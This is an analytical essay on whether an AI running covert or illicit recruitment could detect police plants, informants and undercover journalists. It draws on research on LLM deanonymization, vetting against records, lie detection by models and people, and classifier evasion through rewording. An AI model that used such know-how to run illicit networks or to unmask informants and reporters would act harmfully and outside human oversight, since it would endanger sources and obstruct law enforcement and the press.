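The larger problem is that an observer sees everyone he is sent to check, while recruits who deal only with the AI know nothing of each other. If 0.45% of accepted candidates are plants and 20 observers check 50 recruits each, the chance that at least one observer is a plant is about 9%, and that observer would know 50 people. If 10% were plants, the chance would be 88%. The AI would screen somewhat better, but it would create the kind of well-informed insider that keeping recruits apart was meant to avoid.

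Vouching also requires the guarantor to fear what will happen to him if his guarantee proves false, and an AI can only withhold pay or stop offering work. That is a mild penalty for a helper who has earned a few hundred dollars, and a police force or a newspaper could offer him far more to vouch for a plant. The AI could give guarantors more to lose by relying on helpers with a long record of good work, as the jihadi forums did with reputation. But a plant can build a record too, and an intelligence service relied on one such record before the Khost attack.

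An AI might also rely on existing trust by winning over one well-connected person who then brings in friends. Those friends would know each other, so the regress would end in their shared past, as it does for a human group. But the AI would still have to judge that first person through messages, and if he were a plant, whoever he worked for would know everyone he brought in.

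## Checking a recruit's story against records

An AI that can't send anyone to meet a recruit can still look him up. Suppose a man writes that he grew up in Leeds, drove lorries for ten years and lost his licence in 2023. Parts of that life may appear in school photographs, company registers, court lists, old forum posts or leaked customer databases. He doesn't control those records, so they are better evidence than anything he chooses to send. A human handler might spend an evening searching for him, while an AI could read everything it finds and do the same for every other applicant.

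One argument that an AI recruiter would catch more plants than a human is that it can compare a recruit's life story with far more public and leaked material. This holds only if records of the recruit's life exist, the AI can reach them, gaps in them mean something, and nobody has planted false ones. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives good evidence that the records exist and that an AI can find them, at least for people who have put a lot about themselves online. There is weaker evidence that gaps mean much, and some states do plant records.

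### Looking up a name

The experiment closest to looking up a recruit is *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave an AI agent the full names and main affiliations of 30 consenting scientists and let it search the web for anything else about them. The most accurate version, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found an average of 96 facts per person for under $3, and reviewers who checked the facts by hand judged 93% of them correct. Human experts found about 15 facts per person, all correct. The Gemini version took 21 minutes per person and the experts took 18, but a version running on GPT-4o found 70 facts in about five minutes.

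The agent got 7% of its 96 facts about each scientist wrong, or nearly seven facts. A version running on GPT-4.1 found slightly more facts but got 21% of them wrong, or about 21 per person. A recruiter that treated every mismatch with these facts as a lie would doubt almost every honest applicant.

Some errors may be hallucinations, which are statements by a model that no source supports. Researchers have hardly measured how often these occur in such searches. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviewed AI tools that gather public information, and only one of the 48 papers it examined in full gave a rate. That rate was 4%, for a system that searched a private, curated collection of documents, which is much tidier than the open web.

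### Finding the person behind an alias

An AI could also check whether the applicant is really someone else. A reporter posing as an out-of-work driver has probably published a lot under her real name, and linking the applicant to that work would be much stronger evidence than a missing record. Most of the research is about this kind of matching, but it studies ordinary internet users rather than plants.

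Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built a system of four cooperating agents that collected a pseudonymous user's posts and extracted personal details from them, but they still needed manual searches to link those details to a name. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated that step too. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The team removed names, links and other direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts, then asked an agent with web access to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67%), named 25 wrongly and gave no answer for 86, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

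A larger test by the same team worked in the opposite direction, starting with a LinkedIn profile and looking for its owner's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. This is closer to the task of a recruiter who has a name and wants to know what else that person has written. When set cautiously enough that 99% of its matches were correct, the system found 45% of the accounts, while an older statistical method found 0.1%.

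The gain over older methods was smaller when the data were already tidy. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave models a person's ratings of two films, with errors added to the scores and dates, and asked which of 1,000 anonymous viewing histories belonged to that person. GPT-5 was right 79.2% of the time, the older method 56.0% and Claude 4.5 53.3%. They also gave a web-searching agent 40 search histories that AOL had released, chosen because they repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. The researchers could confirm ten of the agent's identifications from public evidence.

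A recruit's own messages may be enough to identify him. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 named the Reddit account behind 31% of comments with no other context, and the author of 56% of a set of private peer reviews. Accuracy was lower on AI-written text, and many recruits, genuine or not, may use AI to write their messages.

Nearly all of a recruiter's applicants will be exactly who they seem, so a matching system must avoid pairing them with strangers. Lermen and colleagues give the formula for this. If a share $\pi$ of people have a true match somewhere in the data, the share of the system's claimed matches that are correct is

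$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + \pi \cdot \text{FMR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPIR}}.$$

TPR is the share of people with a match whom the system matches correctly, and FMR is the share of them it matches to the wrong person. FPIR is the share of people without a match whom the system matches to someone anyway. The team estimated from tests on Reddit users that, if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the system would still correctly match about 9% of the people who had one, with 90% of its matches correct.

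That figure is less certain than it looks, and the team calls its reading of it a conjecture. When true matches are this rare, 90% precision requires an FPIR of about one in a million, but the team tested only about 5,000 users without a match. A single false match among them would have cut the estimated precision to about 4%, so there were presumably none. But a true rate as high as 0.06% could also produce no errors in 5,000 trials, and then only 1.5% of the claimed matches would be right. The estimate is much more reliable when 2% of recruits are plants, as in the earlier example. If every plant had something to match, about 75% of the matches would be correct even at the 0.06% error rate. But the system would find only 9% of the plants.

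Exposing an alias also doesn't prove that someone is a plant. A genuine volunteer for illegal work has good reason to give a false name too, so the AI would have to find out who the recruit is and whether he works for anyone else.

### People who leave few records

Most of these studies used people who were easy to find. Chen and colleagues chose scientists because they had rich public records, and Lermen and colleagues note that people who link their accounts are easier to identify than most pseudonymous users. In another Lermen test, which matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, the system found 48.1% of people who had mentioned ten or more of the same films in both sets of posts, but only 3.1% of those with one film in common.

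*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) shows the same dependence. Wen and Li invented 822 interviews based on public information about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to web pages about themselves. The five best model configurations each identified 47% to 48% of these people. When the right name appeared in the search results, the models chose it 91% of the time, but even the best configuration's searches turned up the name for only 53% of people. Wen and Li also tested 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published in anonymised form, and could verify matches for only 43 of them (3.4%). The two results aren't strictly comparable, because nobody outside Anthropic knows who the real interviewees were and a smaller model did the searching. Still, they suggest that finding nothing about somebody is normal.

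Someone who carries a parcel for $25 probably has less of a public trail than a conference author. He may be young, new to the country or uninterested in posting online. Any records he has may also conflict for innocent reasons. According to *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026), comparing documents can expose mistakes in a forged set, but legitimate applicants can also have several accounts and changing addresses. The study did not measure how often such a comparison would wrongly flag legitimate applicants.

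Shared names cause the opposite problem, in which a record exists but belongs to someone else. A dispute over TransUnion's name-only matching reached the US Supreme Court in 2021 and helped motivate a test in *ProfileFoundry* (2026). The test gives a model a customer's file and an outside alert, and the model must decide whether they concern the same person. For some customers, the history stops too early to tell, and the right answer is to pass the case on. An AI recruiter working alone has nobody to pass the case to, so it has to accept the person, reject him or ask him for more information.

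Suppose a strict check flags every candidate with thin records, and that this includes 15% of genuine candidates and 60% of plants. These rates are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. Among 1,000 candidates with 20 plants, the check flags 12 plants and 147 genuine people, so only about 7.5% of those it flags are plants. For half of them to be plants, the share of genuine people with thin records would have to fall from 15% to about 1.2%. By the rule in the first section, rejecting everyone flagged is worthwhile only if the harm from one plant is more than about 12 times the value of one genuine recruit.

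### Judging a contradiction

Even with good records, a model has to decide what a contradiction means. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) tested this by simulating the daily lives of about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, and generating the phone, bank, vehicle and government records those lives would leave. Sixteen models then answered questions from the records. In three of the 32 tasks, a caller gave a false account of an incident. Fifteen models got full marks on the task about a hoax emergency call, and twelve on the one about a stabbing.

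A disappearance case was harder. Claude Opus 5 accepted the caller's account because his phone had stayed in one place, although it had also retrieved camera records of his car moving. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol named the caller as a suspect based on the same kind of evidence, and noted that the records didn't show who was driving. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Opus 5 was given an earlier version of the task that contained a staging error, and every model tried each task only once.

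The models did far worse when they had no story to check. Five tasks asked them to identify the person behind a crime, and none of the 16 models succeeded. Several named people who had been nearby and had a gun or a criminal record. OpenAI's four GPT-6 models declined to name anyone in all five. This is mildly good news for an AI recruiter, because a recruit supplies a definite story, and the models were best at checking one. But the models had phone, bank and number-plate records that companies and governments normally keep to themselves.

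Wen and Li found a weakness that matters more for screening. They replaced true details in 143 of their interviews with plausible false ones, which cut the models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%. Several of the reasoning models flagged the contradictions but attributed them to transcription errors and kept their original identification. Wen and Li had told the models to identify someone, so a model told to look for lies might behave differently. But a recruiter with posts to fill also has a reason to accept a candidate.

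### Records that a state prepares in advance

Russian intelligence officers lived in Brazil for years as ordinary Brazilians before the federal police uncovered them in what PBS described as a years-long hunt. They had genuine birth certificates and passports that supported their stories. NDTV reported that Russia's spy agencies might have planted the birth records about 30 years earlier.

The planted records failed because so few other records supported them. Jane Bradley, one of the New York Times reporters who investigated the case, said in an interview carried by WUWF (2025) that the police could find no record of the supposed father of one officer, Sergey Cherkasov. The police then searched for other people who had genuine birth certificates but no trace of a life in Brazil until they appeared as adults and quickly collected identity documents. According to a New York Times report carried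 by the NZ Herald, agents looked for patterns in millions of records, and did much of the work by hand because some of the databases were hard to link.

The case supports the idea that gaps can expose even a carefully prepared identity, and a machine could presumably have done some of the manual work faster. But the police had access to national registers, and they had already caught one officer, so they knew what to look for. An AI recruiter would normally have only public records and leaked data.

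The covers also worked for years, and the number that remain undetected is unknown. Even the agencies that run undercover operations may not know how often those operations fail. The Washington Times (2022) reported that an inspector general found the FBI did not know how many of its undercover national security operations had been compromised through poor supervision.

Few organisations that use plants can prepare a birth record decades ahead. A newspaper can't, and a local police force often can't. An officer who takes a new name for a six-month operation may have only a driving licence and a recent social media account to support it. A thorough search is most likely to catch that sort of plant, if the recruiter can tell him apart from the many genuine people whose records are just as sparse.

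### When the story is true

An informant who gives his real name passes all of these checks, however many records the AI can read, because his past is genuine.

Suppose 12 of the 20 plants in the last example have invented identities and the other eight are real people who agreed to inform. If 90% of the invented identities look thin, and informants look thin as often as anyone else, 60% of the plants still look thin.

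| | Came forward | Rejected as thin | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine recruits | 980 | 147 | 833 |
| Plants with invented identities | 12 | 10.8 | 1.2 |
| Informants with true histories | 8 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

The check nearly eliminates invented identities. Informants, however, make up 0.8% of the candidates both before and after it, since it rejects them at the same rate as genuine people. A network of 100 recruits drawn from the remaining candidates would still have about a 62% chance of containing a plant, compared with 87% without the check.

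Records do sometimes expose informants, but through their contacts with their handlers. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Drug cartel used FBI phone data, cameras to find and kill informants* reports that a hacker working for a cartel found them that way. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025), which covers the spread of surveillance technology, made the case public. HSToday's *Sinaloa Hack of FBI Phone Part of ‘Existential’ Tech Surveillance Threat* quotes the audit as confirming that such compromises had affected FBI operations and threatened the safety of the bureau's sources.

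Human criminals have already gone well beyond searching the web, using hired hackers and insiders with database access. An AI recruiter could try to hire the same people, at the same risk as hiring observers. A system with strong hacking skills might not need them, which could give it an advantage against informants, though none of this research on matching people to records tested that.

Intelligence services can also use biometric checks at borders to identify spies who travel under aliases, according to a report in The Economist cited by Fox 10 Phoenix. In the same report, a CIA technology officer said in 2018 that surveillance in 30 countries was so mature that local security services no longer needed to follow the agency's officers. An AI that searches public and leaked material would be much less able to check a recruit's story than a service with these tools.

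The AI has an advantage over a remote handler who searches by hand, mostly because it is cheaper. Lermen and colleagues make the same point about their own system, which relies on clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise. A handler could pay for the same models and check his recruits just as thoroughly, so the advantage is largest over handlers who don't bother. It mostly helps the AI catch officers and journalists with hastily invented identities. It may also help catch some fabricators, such as one who claims a job that public records show he never had. It helps little against a cover that a state has spent decades preparing.

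If police forces learned that AI recruiters were checking records, they could send informants instead of officers, and the check would then cover even fewer plants. In the example, if all 20 plants were informants, the check would reject three of them along with 147 genuine recruits. Plants would make up 2% of those rejected, the same as their share of all recruits. A newspaper would find the switch to informants harder because its reporters need to get in themselves.

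## Judging truthfulness from words

An informant who gives his real name and past lies only about being on the recruiter's side. No official record contradicts that lie, so the recruiter can judge it only by what he says and how he says it. An AI recruiter will usually have only his messages.

In experiments, people detect lies slightly better than a coin toss would, although many people think a good interviewer can tell when someone is lying. Language models tested in 2025 and 2026 did about as well as people, despite being trained on far more writing than any interviewer has read. Programs trained on examples of lies score higher in the laboratory, but those lies are very different from a plant's.

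### How well people do

The usual benchmark for human lie detection is *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis that pools results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether 4,435 others were lying. The judges had no training or equipment and based their judgments on a brief encounter with a stranger. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

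Those two rates imply that the judges called about 57% of statements true, although usually only half were. This tendency is called truth bias, and Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, built his truth-default theory around it. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) summarises the theory as saying that people mostly speak honestly and mostly believe what they hear. They start to doubt when prompted by something such as an inconsistency, an obvious motive or a warning from someone else. Believing by default does little harm among friends and colleagues, who rarely lie about anything important, but a good plant takes care not to prompt doubt.

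In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, 20 of them plants, a recruiter with the average judge's error rates would catch about 9 plants and turn away 382 genuine recruits, or 41 for each plant caught. Tossing a coin for each candidate would turn away 49 for each plant caught. A real recruiter would be unlikely to reject four in ten candidates on a hunch. The error rates come from experiments in which half the statements are lies. This design is so common that Levine and Serota (2025), in *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*, reanalysed the 2006 data with its effects in mind.

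Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a later comparison of individual judges by Bond and DePaulo, in which those with professional experience did no better than those without it. The best score was about 75%, no higher than the best score expected if every judge had guessed.

*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) describes two explanations psychologists have for why people often fail to catch lies. One is that people look for the wrong signs. For example, people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact (Levine, 2018). The other is that liars give off few useful signs. Of the 158 possible cues researchers have examined, most had no connection with lying and the rest had a weak one.

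If people misjudge truthfulness mainly because they hold false beliefs about the signs of lying, an AI recruiter with correct beliefs could do much better. If the signs are faint, even an AI that read them perfectly would learn little from them. The evidence favours faint signs. Hartwig and Bond found that people's judgements follow the valid cues reasonably well, and Bogaard, in an experiment with 246 participants, found only a small correlation between knowing the right verbal cues and telling truths from lies.

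Bond and DePaulo also found that judges who watched silent video were the worst at detecting lies, while those who read a transcript did about as well as those who heard the speaker, with or without a picture. An AI that works through text therefore loses very little ability to recognise lies. It does lose other things by never meeting candidates, such as the danger that a meeting poses to an impostor.

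Judging from text alone may help a little. Bond and DePaulo found that people tend to regard the person they are talking to as honest, so a handler who has chatted with a recruit for an hour may judge him less accurately than a colleague who only reads the messages. People who badly want to be believed also appear more deceptive than others. A genuine volunteer for dangerous work has good reason to be nervous, so a recruiter who treats nervousness as a sign of deception may turn him away.

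### What language models manage

*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Google's gemini-1.5-flash judged whether people were lying. The researchers varied the length and type of statement, the medium, the share of lies and the persona they gave the model, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate. Michigan State University (2025), where Markowitz works, counts over 19,000 AI participants, but all of them were runs of one model, so the results provide little evidence about other models.

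The model's best accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about feelings towards friends. It tended to believe those statements, but when it watched interviews with people suspected of cheating, it judged most of them to be lying. Telling it that it was an FBI agent made no meaningful difference to its accuracy or to how readily it believed people. An AI recruiter that treated every candidate as a suspect might well do the same and reject nearly everybody.

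For the 2026 study, Markowitz and Levine gave models research literature to consult. They asked scholars behind seven theories of deception to pick each theory's most important works, and chose the works themselves where nobody replied or agreed. A program then found the passages closest to each statement and gave them to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The models were OpenAI's gpt-4o, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6, Meta's llama3 and DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash. They judged 700 statements, including hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and students' denials that they had cheated at a trivia game. Each model judged every statement under each theory, with and without the passages, for a total of 39,200 judgements.

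The passages didn't improve accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without. Models without the passages recognised 62% of truths and 44% of lies, and models with them recognised 60% of truths and 47% of lies. Both results are close to the human figures. Even the models without passages received a short statement of the theory's main principles, so the study shows that reading the literature adds nothing to a summary of it, but doesn't compare models given a theory with models given none.

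The theory the models followed strongly affected which mistakes they made. The verifiability approach holds that honest people offer details someone could check, while liars avoid them. Models that followed it caught 78% of the lies but also doubted 61% of the truths. Models that followed truth-default theory, which holds that most people are honest, caught 13% of the lies and doubted 11% of the truths. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule to use when they had no real evidence, but did not give them better evidence. Levine, who devised truth-default theory, took no part in building the system or calculating the results.

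The table applies these error rates to the running example of 980 genuine recruits and 20 plants, on the generous assumption that plants are as easy to catch as the liars in the experiments.

| Judge | Lies caught | Truths doubted | Plants caught (of 20) | Genuine recruits rejected (of 980) | Rejected per plant caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 10 | 490 | 49 |
| People (Bond and DePaulo) | 47% | 39% | 9 | 382 | 41 |
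| Four models, average of seven theories | 45% | 39% | 9 | 383 | 42 |
| Models using truth-default theory | 13% | 11% | 3 | 111 | 43 |
| Models using the verifiability approach | 78% | 61% | 16 | 594 | 38 |
| Models using details and complications | 65% | 45% | 13 | 443 | 34 |

The last row shows the most accurate of the seven theories, which holds that true accounts are more detailed and mention more complications. Even with this theory, the recruiter would lose 34 genuine people for every plant it stopped, compared with about 6 for the imaginary screener in the first section. Changing an AI recruiter's instructions could make it more suspicious or more trusting, but would hardly change the number of genuine people it lost for each plant it stopped.

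The study's opinions about friends are probably the closest match to a plant's central lie, since a plant also claims a sympathy he doesn't feel. Under six of the theories, the models judged between 50% and 54% of these opinions correctly.

### Why laboratory scores shrink

Some cited figures are much higher, such as the 98% that Mulligan gives for a system that judges faces on video. If the system were right about 98% of plants and 98% of genuine recruits, it would catch nearly all 20 plants and reject about 20 genuine people. That would more or less settle the question in favour of the AI, at least for recruits willing to appear on camera.

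There are good reasons to share his doubts about how it would do in the field. People judge truthfulness worst from video without sound. The psychologist Paul Ekman popularised the idea that hidden emotions leak out through brief facial expressions, but Markowitz and Levine cite a survey in which deception researchers rated that idea poorly. A machine might still pick up movements that people miss, so neither point is decisive. The bigger concern is how laboratories arrive at high scores.

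The best evidence on detecting lies from words covers text. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of research on programs that learn to recognise lies from examples. The 3,653 programs averaged 74.4% accuracy when half the statements were lies. They did far better than unaided people, and about as well as experts who score transcripts by hand against a checklist. The reviewers suspect that accuracy has a ceiling of 70% to 75%, which advances in computing have not raised.

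They also found that a study's design affected its score more than how sophisticated the program was. Only about 12% of the reports used statements whose truth someone could fully verify. Others told volunteers to lie, or treated a plausible clue, such as a court's decision, as proof that a witness had lied. Markowitz and Levine mention another team that scored nearly 80% on trial testimony with models such as gpt-4o, but their own four models scored between 56% and 64% on testimony from the same collection under six of the theories.

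A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, can also pass a test by learning the wrong thing. A quarter of the 289 reports used one set of hotel reviews, in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid writers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A program can score well by telling the two groups of writers apart, without learning anything about lying. A system trained on faces could have the same problem if its liars and truth-tellers differed in lighting, camera or mood. I'd want to know how the 98% system handled this before giving the figure any weight.

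The most useful check of a program is to test it on data that its makers did not collect. Researchers had done this for only 24% of the models in the review, and predicted accuracy was 4.7 percentage points lower than in tests on familiar data. Some programs do much worse. Loconte and colleagues cite one trained on false opinions that did no better than chance on false intentions. For an AI recruiter, every candidate's messages would be unfamiliar data, since nobody has a collection of recruitment messages by known plants to train it on.

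The programs also have trouble when lies are rare. When 90% of the statements belonged to one class, the programs' average predicted accuracy was 83.6%, whereas always choosing the larger class would have been 90% accurate. The imbalance is greater in the running example, where 98% of the candidates are genuine.

It is less clear whether newer models would change these results. Loconte and colleagues searched for studies in March 2025, so their review leaves out the past year and a half. In the studies they found, large language models did 1.2 percentage points worse than simple statistical programs, probably because most researchers only prompted them. Smaller language models that researchers had trained for the task did 3.5 points better than the simple programs. Claude-sonnet-4-6, one of the newer models in the theory study, was the most accurate of the four tested there and the most likely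 to judge people truthful. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in autumn 2026.

If the signs of lying in text are faint, even a stronger model would be limited in how accurately it could detect lies. Quite different methods get similar scores, which suggests such a limit but doesn't prove it. Writing evidently carries more information than a human reader notices, since recent models can name the author of a single Reddit comment about a third of the time. But a model can learn an author's style from years of posts under the same name, and it has no comparable record of how a particular stranger writes when he lies.

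### Mostly true stories, well told

The liars in these experiments are mostly ordinary people who invent something short for a small payment. About 42% of the reports in the review dealt with fake reviews and 16% with past experiences, and 82% used English text. By contrast, an undercover officer practises his role, and much of what he says about himself may be true. An informant may never say anything false about his life.

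*When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) came closer than most studies to an undercover plant's situation. Loconte and Kleinberg asked 1,042 people to describe something that had happened to them, such as a car accident or a job interview, and then rewrite it with lies that would bring them an advantage. The participants then marked their own lies. On average, about a third of the deceptive version was false, and nearly half the lies drew on the writer's own past experience.

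The best program, a version of Meta's Llama-3-8B that the researchers trained on these accounts, was right 64% of the time. It caught 73% of the deceptive versions and wrongly flagged 45% of the true ones. In the running example, it would reject about 30 genuine recruits for each plant it caught. A ready-made lie detector scored 79% on its own data but 56% here, where it caught only 35% of the deceptive versions. The Llama program did better on accounts with more lies in them, which is a problem for screening because a plant who stays close to his own life tells few lies and gives few other clues.

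Genuine recruits lie too, and this may be the worst problem for this approach. They exaggerate their skills and hide debts and convictions. In Loconte and Kleinberg's experiment, 160 participants had to inflate their experience to get a job, which is a common lie. A perfect lie detector would flag people like them along with the plants. The recruiter needs to know whether a candidate works for someone else, but the experiments measure only whether some of what he said was false.

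Candidates may also have an AI polish their wording. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) tested how well a classifier that judged 78% of personal stories correctly withstands rewording. They had people or Meta's Llama 3.3 reword statements that the classifier had judged correctly with high confidence, aiming to reverse the verdict while keeping the meaning. Each rewriter had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's score after every one. The analysis covered 501 of these sequences, after the team dropped rewrites that changed the meaning or became too short.

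Llama got the classifier to accept 90.6% of the lies as true, compared with 52.7% for people. The 90.6% overstates the danger to a recruiter, because candidates wouldn't see their scores or get ten tries. On its first attempt, Llama succeeded with 53.8% of the lies. When asked only to paraphrase, with no mention of truth or lies, it still got 35.4% accepted. Some of those lies' scores might have moved towards the middle after any change, because the team had picked statements with extreme scores.

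Suppose a recruiter's classifier would normally catch 16 of the 20 plants. If paraphrasing let 35.4% of those 16 through, the classifier would catch about 10. Plants could cause this drop without trying to deceive the classifier, since translating or tidying up a message may have a similar effect.

When Llama tried to reword true statements to look false, it succeeded with only 4.2% of them, whereas people succeeded with 52.2%. Pfründer and colleagues think this is because the classifier labels the model's writing style as honest. If every candidate used such a model, the classifier would label nearly all of them honest, so it would reject few genuine recruits but also catch few plants.

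The team attacked one small classifier, and a language model that questions a recruit and reasons about his answers might be harder to fool. But much of what these classifiers measure is style, and a plant can now adopt someone else's style for free.

### Acting on an accusation

A remote handler could run the same software as an AI recruiter but might not follow its verdicts. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people saw short accounts of events such as surgery or a car accident, each with a lie-detecting AI's verdict on a 100-point scale. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers set its accuracy at either 89% or 54%. Participants gave their own verdicts on the same scale.

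On average, people moved the score 19 points towards truth when the AI called an account a lie, but only 5 points towards a lie when it called an account true. They resisted the accusations most when the AI was most confident. These adjustments lowered the good AI's score on the first section's accuracy index from 0.90 to 0.76, but made no significant difference to the poor AI's accuracy. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to depart further from its verdicts.

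An AI recruiter could get the full benefit of a good lie detector because no one would soften its verdicts, whereas a human handler would lose some of that benefit. This advantage depends on having a good detector, and the experimenters made up the 89% figure.

Whether people should believe the AI's accusations also depends on the base rate. Half of the accounts in the experiment were lies, so rejecting a confident accusation was usually a mistake when the AI was good. Among the 1,000 candidates, the same 89% detector would catch about 18 plants and accuse about 108 genuine recruits. Roughly 86% of its accusations would be wrong, which makes reluctance to believe them look much more sensible. A handler who took on a few accused candidates because he liked them might let in some plants, but most of the people he took on would probably be genuine.

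### Questions whose answers can be checked

Judges do better when they can question someone or check what he says. In truth-default theory, the two best ways to catch a lie are finding evidence and getting a confession, and the 2026 experiments with models allowed neither. Levine and five colleagues similarly concluded in 2014 that skilled lie detectors prompt people for revealing information instead of watching how they behave.

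Other findings also support this, though the gains are moderate. Maria Hartwig, the psychologist who studied why lie catchers fail, has also studied interviews in which the questioner plans how to use evidence they already have. The 2025 study of AI accusations lists this among several methods that can raise people's accuracy to around 70%. Loconte and colleagues' review reports 71% accuracy for interviews designed to make lying mentally harder, compared with 56% for standard ones, although Levine and two co-authors have published a critique of the research behind such figures.

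Machines may gain more from good questioning than people do. The 2025 study also describes an experiment with transcripts of interviews that included unexpected questions. Ordinary readers judged 54.7% of the transcripts correctly, expert judges 59.4%, and trained programs between 69.4% and 77.3%. This is a fairer test of what an AI recruiter might do than judging hotel reviews, because the questions were designed to expose differences between liars and truth-tellers.

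Reading someone else's good interview isn't enough by itself, however. The 2026 study of deception theories included 67 interview transcripts from the 2014 research on expertise. When guided by truth-default theory or by details and complications, the four models judged about 70% correctly. Calling everyone honest would have scored about 93%, since 62 of the 67 people were honest. The evidence is weak because there were only five liars, but it suggests the models missed what the interviews had brought out or doubted honest answers too readily.

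An AI can use what it finds in the records search described in the previous section to write questions about a candidate's life. Unlike a human handler, it can easily prepare separate questions for each of a thousand candidates. I expect this to be its best method of judging a story, though none of these experiments tried the combination on anyone resembling a plant. Like the records search itself, it would do little to detect an informant, who can answer every question about his own life truthfully.

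## Long conversations, and whether the recruiter can be talked round

The argument from patience is that an AI that is good at asking questions can talk to thousands of candidates at once for months, keep every answer, and never get bored or lonely. A plant would have to keep his invented life consistent all that time, so sooner or later his answers would contradict each other and the AI would notice.

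*The Digital Case Officer* makes a version of this argument. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, wrote the paper in 2025 for US intelligence leaders. It describes an AI that recalls past conversations word for word, keeps up friendly small talk for months and develops hundreds of potential sources at once. The paper came out of workshops with former intelligence officers, lawyers and people from the AI industry. It is a proposal and reports no tests. Its main illustration is a fictional day in 2028, written by a language model. In that story, the AI becomes suspicious of a source because the source's device connects to a network linked to espionage and because of patterns in the source's online presence, not because of anything in their long conversation.

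### Time, memory and numbers

Patience combines three advantages that work in different ways: time, memory and the number of candidates.

More time gives a plant more chances to contradict himself, but genuine recruits also misremember dates and tidy up embarrassing stories. Suppose a plant with an invented life has a 3% chance each day of contradicting something he said earlier, and a genuine recruit has a 1% chance. (Nobody has measured either rate.) The chance of at least one contradiction within 100 days is

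$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 95\% \quad \text{for the plant and} \quad 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\% \quad \text{for the genuine recruit.}$$

An AI that rejected people for a single contradiction would lose most of its genuine recruits, so it would do better to count contradictions. Rejecting everyone with three or more after 100 days would catch 58% of the plants and lose 8% of the genuine recruits. Rejecting everyone with seven or more after 300 days would catch 80% and lose 3%. In the running example of 980 genuine recruits and 20 plants, the 300-day rule would stop 16 plants and turn away 32 genuine recruits. That is two for each plant caught, compared with about six for the imaginary screener in the first section.

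This is the strongest form of the argument, and it depends entirely on the gap between 3% and 1%. An informant who talks about his own life contradicts himself no more often than anyone else. If eight of the 20 plants were informants, the AI would catch only about ten of the 20, even after 300 days.

An AI recruiter could reread the whole message log before every question, which a human handler with 50 conversations open won't do. Otherwise, its memory is a smaller advantage than it sounds, because a human remote handler has the same log.

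Because an AI recruiter can talk to many candidates, it can hold long conversations without deciding early who deserves its attention. It might also detect that several candidates tell oddly similar stories, though nobody has tested this on plants. Talking to more candidates doesn't improve its judgement of any one of them.

### What an AI interviewer gets people to tell it

The best evidence that an AI can draw people out comes from ordinary hiring. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025 they randomly split 67,056 applications into three groups, assigning 40,103 to an AI that interviewed by phone and 13,557 to human recruiters, and letting the remaining applicants choose between the two. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Both followed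 the same guide, which listed up to 14 topics, and a full interview took 10 to 20 minutes.

The AI's interviews covered an average of 6.8 topics, compared with 5.5 for the human recruiters'. Half of the AI's interviews reached ten topics or more, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.7% received a job offer, compared with 8.7% of those assigned to a human, and 5.4% were still in the job a month after starting, compared with 4.6%. Most of the company's recruiters had expected the AI's interviews to be worse. But 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to a machine, and another 7% ran into technical failures.

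The experiment supports part of the argument from patience. An AI that works through its whole list gets more answers to check. But human recruiters judged every interview and made every hiring decision, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring research, also notes. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the AI could have told an honest applicant from a dishonest one.

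It also didn't test whether anyone could catch an impostor. The questions were about commuting, pay, career goals and past jobs. The client companies ran their own checks after the offer, and the results don't separate people who failed those checks from people who never turned up. A plant would even do well on the measures of success, since an undercover officer would accept the offer, start on the right day and still be there a month later.

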